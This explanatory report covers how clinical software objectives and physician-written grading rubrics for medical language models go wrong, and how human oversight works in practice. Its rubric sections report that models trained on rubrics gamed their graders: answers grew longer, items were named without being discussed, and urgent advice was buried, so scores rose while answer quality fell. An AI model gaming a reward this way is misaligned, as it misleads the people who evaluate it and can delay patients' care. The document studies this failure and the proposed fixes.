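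Two hospital studies suggest that something like this happened, on a smaller scale. At Franklin Square Hospital Center in Baltimore, Jack McCue and colleagues reviewed 548 adult admissions for pneumonia from a six-month period before the change and the same months a year later. They judged each diagnosis by criteria from antibiotic trials. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 45.9% to 33.8% at admission and from 62.0% to 53.9% at discharge. Misdiagnoses at admission therefore rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, an increase of about 22%. O'Reilly reports a 36% increase, but that figure appears to be how much higher the earlier rate of correct diagnosis was than the later one.

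The other study, *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (2007), compared admissions before and after a 2003 guideline that recommended the same four-hour limit. Pneumonia remained the final diagnosis for about 76% of the patients in 2003 and 59% in 2005, according to The Hospitalist, and the average patient received more antibiotics. O'Reilly mentions a third study, which linked antibiotic overuse encouraged by the target to a severe outbreak at a small rural hospital of *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment.

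Dale Bratzler, who had helped produce the evidence for early treatment, told O'Reilly that the idea of the target pushing doctors towards a pneumonia diagnosis "makes no sense at all." He has a point, because a doctor gains nothing under this measure by diagnosing pneumonia in someone who doesn't have it. But the measure rewards treating before the diagnosis is clear, and a doctor who does so may then write "pneumonia" in the chart to justify the prescription. Bratzler also said that from 2005 hospitals could exclude patients whose diagnosis was uncertain, and that one hospital's experience doesn't prove a national problem.

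National data support him on that last point. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) analyzed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting began and 11% afterwards, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither change was statistically significant. High-scoring hospitals differed from the others mainly in having shorter waits for all their patients, which is itself an improvement.

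The survey could not check whether the diagnoses were right. But if doctors wrongly diagnosed pneumonia in more people, they must have missed it in about as many others for the total to stay level. A rise from 10% to 11% would mean a tenth more diagnoses, and the survey could have failed to detect a change that modest. It also did not identify which hospitals had a financial stake in the measure. An earlier study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance program had found that those with higher timing scores gave more antibiotics for conditions such as heart failure and asthma.

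Chassin and colleagues write that the target "undoubtedly" led doctors to give antibiotics to people without pneumonia. That is probably right for some hospitals, but the national figures don't show a widespread increase. They also thought that excluding uncertain diagnoses left the basic flaw in place, and proposed that any national measure of care should pass four tests:

- Strong research shows that the care improves patients' health.
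- The measure captures whether patients actually received that care.
- Few other steps stand between the care and the benefit.
- The measure has little or no chance of causing harm as a side effect.

By their count, 22 measures passed out of the 28 that the Joint Commission shared with Medicare in 2010. The antibiotic target failed the last test, even after Medicare relaxed it to six hours.

The National Quality Forum, which endorses quality measures, dropped the four-hour target in April 2007 because of its unintended consequences and a change in professional guidelines, but Medicare kept it for patients discharged before January 2009. *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008) explains that the target was tied to hospitals' annual payment updates, so Medicare had to wait for its next payment rule. A hospital can edit its own alerts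 much faster, but it will usually keep an alert built to satisfy a federal measure for as long as the measure lasts.

### A pain alert paid for by a drug company

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices its record system for free and made some of its money by building alerts for drug companies. It admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) that an opioid manufacturer had paid it for an alert meant to increase sales of extended-release opioids, which are long-acting, highly addictive painkillers.

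The two companies had first discussed a tool to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse but did not pursue it. In April 2015, a Practice Fusion employee estimated that a pain alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. The $959,700 contract contained a different objective, committing both companies to follow national guidelines and not to encourage the use of the manufacturer's products.

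The alert went live in July 2016. It prompted doctors to record a pain score, go through a longer questionnaire with patients who had high scores or chronic pain, and then choose a treatment plan from a menu. The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, on an equal footing with physical therapy, ordinary painkillers and surgery, even for patients who had never taken an opioid. Less than four months earlier, the CDC had advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and to start with short-acting opioids if they prescribed any. Staff at both companies had read that advice while designing the alert but left it out.

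The system worked as designed. A test patient with two high pain scores would have triggered the right message every time. The official purpose, a follow-up plan for patients in pain, came from a federal quality measure. A doctor could have objected to the menu, but the screen would not have shown her who had paid for it.

She would also have had trouble noticing any effect on her own prescribing. By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared for 7.5 million patients. Even if the sales estimate was accurate, the alert added fewer than one opioid patient for every 2,700 patients who triggered it.

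It is unclear how many prescriptions the alert caused. Practice Fusion told the manufacturer that doctors were shifting from short-acting to extended-release opioids, and providers who received the alerts prescribed more of the extended-release drugs than those who didn't. But doctors who treat a lot of pain would see more pain alerts and prescribe more opioids anyway. The company's own figures showed that pain eased in only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids, the lowest share among the five types of drug it compared. Those patients may have been in worse pain to begin with, so this doesn't prove that the drugs worked badly. It was still a reason to look into the program, but the two companies continued it.

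Clinical staff took part in the design. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer and colleagues drafted the alert with the manufacturer's director of online marketing. At the marketers' request, the chief medical officer approved adding extended-release opioids, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs. Someone who knew more about pain medicine might have objected, but that would not have changed what the manufacturer was paying for, and the employee who closed the deal earned a commission on it.

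The warnings from inside the companies concerned legal issues. In April 2014, a colleague told a Practice Fusion salesperson that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications. In December 2016, a lawyer for the manufacturer considered pausing the program, but the materials Practice Fusion then assembled for her company's legal review did not explain the program's commercial purpose. The alert ran until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. The public learned of the arrangement in January 2020 through the government's investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

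Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in a settlement that also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The government alleged that drug companies had helped choose the guidelines behind sponsored alerts, set the criteria that triggered them and in some cases drafted the text. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid scheme, so the claims about the other alerts remain allegations. The agreement requires an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before the company can use it.

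### Double-booking the patients most likely to miss appointments

Missed appointments waste clinic time, so some clinics book two patients into one slot when a model predicts that one of them won't come. If both arrive, they share the doctor's time or one of them waits.

Suppose a clinic has four patients and three slots. Two patients have a 90% chance of arriving, and the other two have a 50% chance. Double-booking the reliable pair would cause a clash 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), while double-booking the other pair would cause one only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A scheduler that minimizes total waiting will therefore double-book the less reliable pair. If one of them takes an unpaid morning off and gets to the clinic, she has a 50% chance of finding somebody else in her slot, a risk the reliable patients don't face because they each have their own slot.

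In the United States, Black patients and patients with low incomes miss more appointments, for reasons that include poverty. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, show that a scheduler can therefore give Black patients longer waits even when every prediction is accurate. The usual objective is a weighted sum of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and doctors' overtime, regardless of which patients wait.

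Informaticists and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) examined Epic's no-show model before using it (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*). The model's inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, so overbooking based on its scores could have diverted care from people who were already disadvantaged. The team rebuilt the model without any personal characteristics, then realized that this would not solve the problem because the model still used a history of missed appointments, which could reflect a job that doesn't allow time off.

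They kept a revised model, but clinics would respond to a high score only in ways that helped the patient. Across 12 clinics, no-shows fell by an average of 9% compared with the year before. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain some of the drop, but the clinics did not have to double-book anyone to get it.

Shanklin and colleagues would also change the objective, but they would keep overbooking and add a term or a limit that spreads long waits more evenly. They report that one version removed the racial gap and kept the schedule about as efficient as the best existing methods. That version must use patients' race, which raises legal questions that vary by jurisdiction. Removing race and everything correlated with it avoids some of those questions but makes the predictions worse. The choice between outreach and fairer overbooking depends partly on money, since phone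 calls and transport cost more than double-booking a slot.

Epic later removed race and sex from its model because of concerns about marginalized groups, according to *No-show Prediction Model Performance Among People With HIV*. The UCSF team's reasoning implies that this change alone would not make overbooking fair. *Estimated no-show rate from the electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*, a 2026 paper, still proposes overbooking. It suggests using Epic's score both to offer reminders and transport and to add patients to a session when enough no-shows seem likely. Basing the number of added patients on expected absences across the whole session would at least avoid putting the burden on a particular pair of patients.

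The predictions can also be poor. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, a 2025 study of 92,457 primary care patients, found an AUROC of 0.58, only a little better than guessing. A wrong prediction leads to an unnecessary phone call when a clinic uses it for outreach, but when the clinic uses it to overbook, patients who intended to come lose part of their appointment.

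### Who noticed

| Case | Objective | Harm | Who noticed | Time until noticed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin hard stop | Fewer orders for two drugs that interact | Four patients had treatment delayed | Researchers monitoring the trial | Within six months | The review board ended the trial |
| Four-hour target | Faster antibiotics for pneumonia | Misdiagnoses and needless antibiotics at some hospitals | Researchers reviewing hospital charts | About three years to the first published study | Medicare moved the limit to six hours |
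| Practice Fusion alert | More sales of extended-release opioids | Doctors saw opioids recommended against guidelines; number of patients harmed unknown | Federal investigators | Date unknown; the alert ran for almost three years | A $145 million settlement and outside approval of sponsored alerts |
| No-show model | Fewer empty appointment slots | Longer waits for disadvantaged patients, avoided at UCSF | The health system's own informaticists and colleagues | Before launch | Outreach replaced overbooking |

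In all four cases, the people who found the problem used information that the system's measure of success left out. The trial's monitors looked at what happened to patients after a blocked order, and the chart reviewers checked whether patients with a pneumonia diagnosis had pneumonia. The investigators had the companies' emails. The UCSF team asked what a clinic would do with a score, which accuracy tests don't measure.

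People in informatics at UCSF caught a bad objective before it reached patients, while Practice Fusion's clinical staff helped build one. We can't tell from these cases how often either happens, because published cases are few and unusual. A problem that a hospital fixes before launch harms nobody, attracts no investigators and rarely leads to a paper.

Suppose informaticists catch 90 of every 100 harmful objectives before launch and publish one of those 90, while outsiders find the other 10 later and publish five. Someone who counted the six published cases would conclude that informaticists catch about 17% of harmful objectives, when they actually catch 90%. The literature could also overstate how many they catch, since a hospital has more reason to write about a problem it caught than about one it missed, and harms that no one notices are never published.

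## Physicians writing the grading criteria for medical language models

The hospital objectives that went wrong were mostly single measures, such as the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours. Good medical advice is hard to sum up with one measure, so developers of language models often use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer. Physicians write many of these rubrics. As with the warfarin warning, someone has to turn clinical judgment into items that software can check. Developers can use a rubric to test a model, train it, or both.

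### From criteria to a score

Suppose a parent types only "My baby has a fever." The prompt comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubrics, but the criteria, points and answers below are illustrative.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age, or says that a baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor at once | +10 | Yes | No |
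| Lists warning signs that need emergency care | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | +5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends frequent feeds | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to dress the baby | +5 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children | −10 | No | No |

The usual formula is

score = points earned, less any penalties ÷ total positive points available

with a negative result counting as zero. The short answer gets 15 of 30 points (50%) and the long one gets 20 (67%). If the long answer also recommended aspirin, it would fall to 33%. Without the aspirin it wins, although it leaves out the question that decides whether this baby needs a doctor today. A physician who noticed this could raise the first criterion to 20 points, which would put the short answer ahead by 63% to 50%.

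Physicians can't grade every answer, so a second language model, the grader, reads each one and marks every criterion as met or not. In a test, the developer averages the scores over many questions. In training, the model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After hundreds of rounds, whatever earns points becomes common, whether or not the physicians meant to encourage it.

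### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Most apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which several physicians validated, apply to many. The best model at launch scored 60% overall and 32% on the 1,000 hardest conversations.

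OpenAI now also uses a version called HealthBench Professional, based on clinicians' own chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. A blog post by the software company Vellum gives these scores, which include an adjustment for the length of the answers:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
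| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% |

Small gaps between companies' own figures mean little. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, warns that OpenAI's scores are not comparable with those in Anthropic's reports. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but a different score on HealthBench Professional, 66.0%, according to a reader's list of figures from Anthropic's report, posted under *System Card* on Hacker News. Fable's safeguards, which pass certain biology questions to another model, may explain some of the difference. On the original HealthBench, the same list has Mythos 5 at 62.7%, close to the best score at launch, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have graded the answers differently.

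### When physicians disagree about a grade

OpenAI also had physicians grade some answers to check the automated grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these grades, from 186 physicians. Each case paired one answer with one consensus criterion, and in 94% of cases exactly two physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion.

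The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. They marked 77% of items as met, and two people marking items as met at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). By this rough calculation, the physicians were a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Differences in strictness explain almost none of the disagreement among physicians. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case or chance for the other 81.8%. Removing the marks of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed clearly.

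Missing information mattered more. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user had left out relevant details or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. As with the pharmacist's request, people filled the gaps in different ways. More detailed test conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in it. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how often one would have disagreed with their own earlier mark.

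A single "correct" grade is therefore misleading. Even an automated grader that matched both physicians when they agreed and one of them when they disagreed would contradict a randomly chosen physician in about 11% of cases. Two physicians also can't settle a disagreement by majority. If the developer records one physician's grade as the truth, the other's equally defensible grade is counted as an error.

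A test can instead keep the disagreement among physicians. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians judge how urgently patients needed care, on a scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Five physicians rated each of 667 cases and remained split on 217. For those 217 cases, the researchers compared the spread of the physicians' ratings with the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs. None of the 12 models matched the physicians closely, and most were too consistent. This approach shows whether a model is uncertain where physicians are, but having five physicians rate each case costs more than having one or two do it.

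### Whether a model can write the rubric

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers have tested how much of the criteria writing a model could do. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics for notes drafted by Hyperscribe, an ambient scribe made by Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians worked on 823 cases, most from real consultations. For each case, a clinician compared three to five draft notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote criteria. A rubric passed if, over three runs, the automated grader's lowest score for the best note was above its highest score for the worst.

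Of the 5,797 rubrics created, 3,060 passed. The rest, nearly half, never reliably reproduced their own author's preference. The researchers used 1,646 of the rubrics that passed, two for each case. The clinicians had the most trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what.

OpenAI's o3 model also wrote one rubric per case from the transcript and the patient's record. The researchers then used all three rubrics to rank ten new notes for each case, and repeated this for seven versions of the scribe. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rubrics put about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order.

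| Versions of the scribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

By the end, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues give two reasons. The notes had improved so much that many scored near 100%, which made them harder to rank, and o3's rubrics had also improved. The second reason is doubtful, because o3 wrote only one rubric for each case and apparently didn't revise it as the notes changed. Every rubric also had to include one criterion on completeness and one on repetition, which would make any two rubrics more alike.

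A clinician's rubric took about 18 minutes to write and cost $29.50, while one written by o3 cost about two cents. A developer could afford machine-written rubrics for every case and check them against clinicians' rubrics on a sample, which is roughly what Shah and colleagues recommend. But the study tested whether notes recorded a consultation faithfully, so it provides little evidence about criteria for medical advice. Canvas Medical funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

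Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, applied machine-written rubrics to treatment decisions. They split each record of a past hospital stay at a random point and gave the model in training only the events before it. A second model, which had the whole record, wrote a question about what to do next and a rubric based partly on what the patient's doctors went on to do. Two orthopedic surgeons and two family doctors reviewed the criteria for cases in their own fields. In a separate blind comparison, they chose between answers from the trained model and GPT-5.

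| | Surgeons (spine cases) | Family doctors (obesity cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria judged relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Criteria modified | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added | 2.7% | 0% |
| Preferred the trained model to GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

The surgeons mostly rejected criteria and rewrote very few, though Nagar and colleagues describe their editing as aggressive. The doctors added few criteria, but this doesn't prove that the rubrics were complete, because the doctors, like the pharmacist listing exceptions, may have overlooked something. With only two doctors in each field, the differences between fields could also reflect the individual doctors.

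The doctors disagreed more about what makes a good answer. The surgeons wanted every possibility covered, and one considered missing something negligent. The family doctors wanted the conclusion first and fewer tests. The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Their length may be why only the surgeons clearly preferred them. A developer who gives both groups the same rubric has to choose between these styles or let users choose.

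Another weakness of basing criteria on what doctors did next is that doctors make mistakes. The researchers excluded patients who died or returned to the hospital within two years, but a patient can recover despite a poor decision. The reviewers also found that the trained model sometimes proposed new drugs without mentioning what the patient was already taking, which is particularly dangerous with opioids. By the time the paper appeared, a public hospital had been using the model for more than six months to draft parts of its notes, which clinicians could edit before saving.

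### Higher scores and worse answers

A rubric can rank ordinary answers well and still be a bad training target, as Goodhart's law would predict. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training two small Qwen models on medical rubrics from a public, automatically generated collection, then scoring the models on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" used the criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. "Appropriateness" used the physicians' consensus criteria, which the training had not included. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

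| Smaller model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the usual weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, scored in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Appropriateness fell by more than half during training, but a developer who looked only at coverage would have thought the training worked. Much of the decline came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Two other language models, comparing answers without a rubric, chose the answer from the model before training in 66% and 94% of pairs.

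Training had made the model's answers four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Even without rubric training, a model can fail to convey how urgent a case is. When Linzmayer and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick one of four levels of urgency, it chose too low a level in 7% of clear cases. When it answered in conversation and a second model judged the urgency its reply conveyed, the level was too low in 26%.

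To find out what the reward encouraged, the researchers edited 300 answers from before training and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A model can therefore gain more by mentioning extra items than it loses by leaving out the most important recommendation.

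Minor criteria also seem easier to satisfy than critical ones. Ismail and colleagues gave three leading models five difficult scenarios written by clinicians. The models met 80% to 90% of the criteria with the lowest weight but only 32% to 42% of those marked critical. This is suggestive at most, because only ten criteria had the lowest weight and the researchers kept only scenarios on which the models scored badly.

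*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which groups related criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group could contain the baby's age, the warning signs and the absence of aspirin, worth 25 points, and another the three items of home care, worth 15. The short answer would then score 25 of 40 (63%) and the long one 15 of 40 (38%), reversing their order. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

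ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 appropriateness points that the model lost in training, so the model still scored much lower than before training. Points from one group can still make up for failure in another, and the answers remained about three times their original length. Reweighting the criteria, which fixed the fever example, did not help.

A simpler method, training the model to imitate sample answers from the same collection, did better on the medical measures. It raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as ProRubric's. But it also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric caused almost no drop. A language model produced all the coverage and appropriateness scores, so nobody knows whether physicians would have ranked the methods the same way. For example, the surgeons who wanted exhaustive answers might have objected less to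 the long ones.

An earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), found the same reversal but explained it differently. Graders with the rubric preferred the trained model, while graders without it preferred the original. Weak graders contributed to the problem by giving credit for half-met criteria or for things an answer only implied. Stronger graders made fewer of these errors but could not penalize failures that the rubric left out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to adding up points. Its results are consistent with both explanations, since grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered only about a third of the loss.

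*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly removing some criteria at each training step so that the model can't rely on a fixed template that satisfies the whole list. On average, though, easy criteria would still account for roughly their usual share of the points, so this alone would not increase the penalty for missing an emergency.

### Errors that no criterion covers

The long answer about the baby would still score 67% if it also recommended ten times the safe dose of acetaminophen, because no criterion mentions the dose. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often rubrics miss such errors. o3 answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test, and another model inserted a single error into a copy of each answer. There were 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. An automated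 grader then scored the original and the altered copy against the same rubric.

The most common result on all three tests was a tie. On HealthBench, the AUROC for telling each original from its altered copy was 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional, the result was close to chance, perhaps because its rubrics averaged about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench.

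Twelve reviewers, mainly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They largely agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change a patient's care in this way, but these were among the errors the rubrics were worst at detecting. A physician writing a rubric can predict that an answer might miss an emergency, but she can't list every wrong number that a model might produce.

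Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added a criterion for each kind of error. It caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the grader also rejected real studies published after its training data ended. The second split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. Among pairs that the rubric had scored equally, it caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were right.

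That false alarm rate could make the search impractical. If one answer in ten contained a serious error and all the flags on the other answers were mistaken, at most one in six flagged answers would have a real problem, and clinicians would again dismiss most of their alerts. Searching only for evidence on doses and thresholds might be more manageable, because those claims are few and easy to look up.

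### Revising a rubric after seeing the answers

Informaticists revise a rule after seeing how it performs, and physicians who write rubrics can sometimes do the same. The Canvas clinicians had draft notes to read. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI's physicians review model outputs, identify the model's failures and help develop the criteria. But physicians who write rubrics seldom find out what happened to the patient afterward. A pharmacist can look up whether a patient on warfarin had the test or started bleeding, but the physician who graded the fever answer will probably never learn whether the parent took the baby to a doctor.

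A model in training keeps changing to produce whatever the rubric rewards, whereas a written rule stays the same while an informaticist studies it. Criteria that worked well on the first batch of answers may therefore work badly 50 steps later. Physicians would need to read new answers during training, particularly the highest-scoring ones, because a mistake in the rubric can give a bad answer a high score.

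Physicians could also compare answers from before and after training without using the rubric or knowing which were which. If they preferred the earlier model in 66% of pairs, as one of the automated judges did, 100 comparisons would usually be enough to detect that preference. They could also object to problems the rubric's writers had not thought of, such as having to read 2,000 characters before reaching the advice to call an ambulance.

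## Reviewing single outputs, supervising the system, and the power to stop it

People use "human oversight" for at least three different jobs. A clinician may check one output, such as a draft note, before it affects a patient. A person or team may supervise the system by looking at its results across many patients. Someone may have the authority to change or withdraw the system. A hospital can have any one of these without the others.

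Suppose 200 doctors at a hospital each see 20 patients a day and use an ambient scribe that leaves a drug allergy out of one note in 500. Each doctor sees the error about once every 25 working days, adds the allergy and moves on. Then an update from the vendor doubles the error rate. Each doctor now makes the correction every 12 or 13 working days, a change few would notice. Across the hospital, omissions rise from 40 a week to 80, which would stand out on a chart if the software recorded the corrections.

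| | Knows | Doesn't know | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor checking a note | This patient's allergy is missing | The error has become twice as common | Correct this note |
| Team supervising the scribe | Omissions have doubled since the update | Which notes still lack an allergy because a doctor missed it | Warn doctors and report the problem |
| Executive in charge of the contract | What the team reports | Problems that nobody reports | Switch the scribe off or make the vendor fix it |

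A physician informaticist could in principle do all of this, but would need time to see patients, access to data from the whole hospital and permission to turn the scribe off.

### How well clinicians check advice

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most patients without a doctor present. In 2024, the clinics' record system had an AI Consult button that sent a patient's notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o and returned its advice. The clinical officer could use the advice or ignore it.

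In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had pressed the button. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of visits. But 115 responses (7.8%) contained a recommendation that the reviewers considered harmful, and clinicians carried 67 of these recommendations at least partly into the final record. In 917 visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the model. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

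Changing nothing was often reasonable, because the reviewers saw no safety problem in the original notes for 922 of the visits. The more worrying cases are the 362 visits in which the notes contained a risk and the model's advice about it was helpful, but the clinician kept to the original plan.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. AHRQ compares clinicians who use AI to pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots turned flying into a monitoring job. They began to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skills, until better design and training reduced these problems.

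But the Kenyan figures have another possible explanation. When the researchers reviewed the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were judgment calls. In most, the model had left something out or had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing the plan. If clinicians tended to stick with what they had written, they would appear to prefer harmful advice even if they ignored the model.

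To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what clinicians would have done without the advice. Suppose 20% of clinicians choose the wrong drug for a case when working alone, and 45% do so after a model recommends it. The advice then accounts for only 25 of those 45 percentage points, although all 45% appear to have followed it. The Kenyan study had no comparison group working without advice, so it can't separate the two explanations.

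All 1,469 visits would have satisfied a policy requiring a clinician to review the model's output, but the policy would not have shown how often the review failed. To find that out, a panel of physicians had to supervise the system by reading records from 16 clinics.

Supervisors can disagree about what counts as harm, too. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had audited 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 100 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries. The quality team and the later panel therefore probably used different standards, or the early cases were easier. The audit is more compatible with the 2.5% of responses that the panel rated as major concerns, since a random sample of 100 would miss all of those about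 8% of the time.

### The redesigned AI Consult

Penda replaced this version of AI Consult in January 2025, partly because clinicians often ignored correct advice.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | When a clinician presses the button | Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis |
| What the clinician sees | Written feedback | A green check mark, a yellow bell or a red pop-up |
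| What the clinician must do | Nothing | Acknowledge red alerts before continuing |

The redesign required many of the decisions that informaticists make about ordinary alerts. The team first considered running the model when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so the team moved the check earlier. In testing, acknowledging a red alert could trigger another check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. The engineers had to break this loop.

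Penda also set the threshold for a red alert in an unusual way, by putting examples of red, yellow and green responses in the model's instructions instead of choosing a number. Missing vital signs always had to trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history did too at first, but the team relaxed this rule because recording everything the model required would have changed the clinicians' work too much. Penda's clinical quality team wrote the specification and tested the tool with the IT team, so clinical and technical staff set the threshold together.

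Korom and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Some of this difference could come from better notes, because the tool prompts clinicians to write more down, and a reviewer may count an unrecorded question as an error even if the clinician asked it. The share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning what triggered one, but the tool was still interrupting about a third of visits.

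A randomized trial then tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other.

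The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction of the result depends on this adjustment, so the study is weak evidence that the tool helps patients. A large effect in either direction is unlikely, since the researchers put the range between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They also found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the AI group's records.

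The trial provides further evidence of how clinicians respond to advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. Clinicians must have followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those 716 cases, so the experts presumably thought that following a red alert only in part was often not enough.

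In this setting, clinicians seem to have relied too little on good advice more often than they relied too much on bad advice. Requiring them to acknowledge an alert ensured that it appeared in front of them, but most still did only part of what it recommended.

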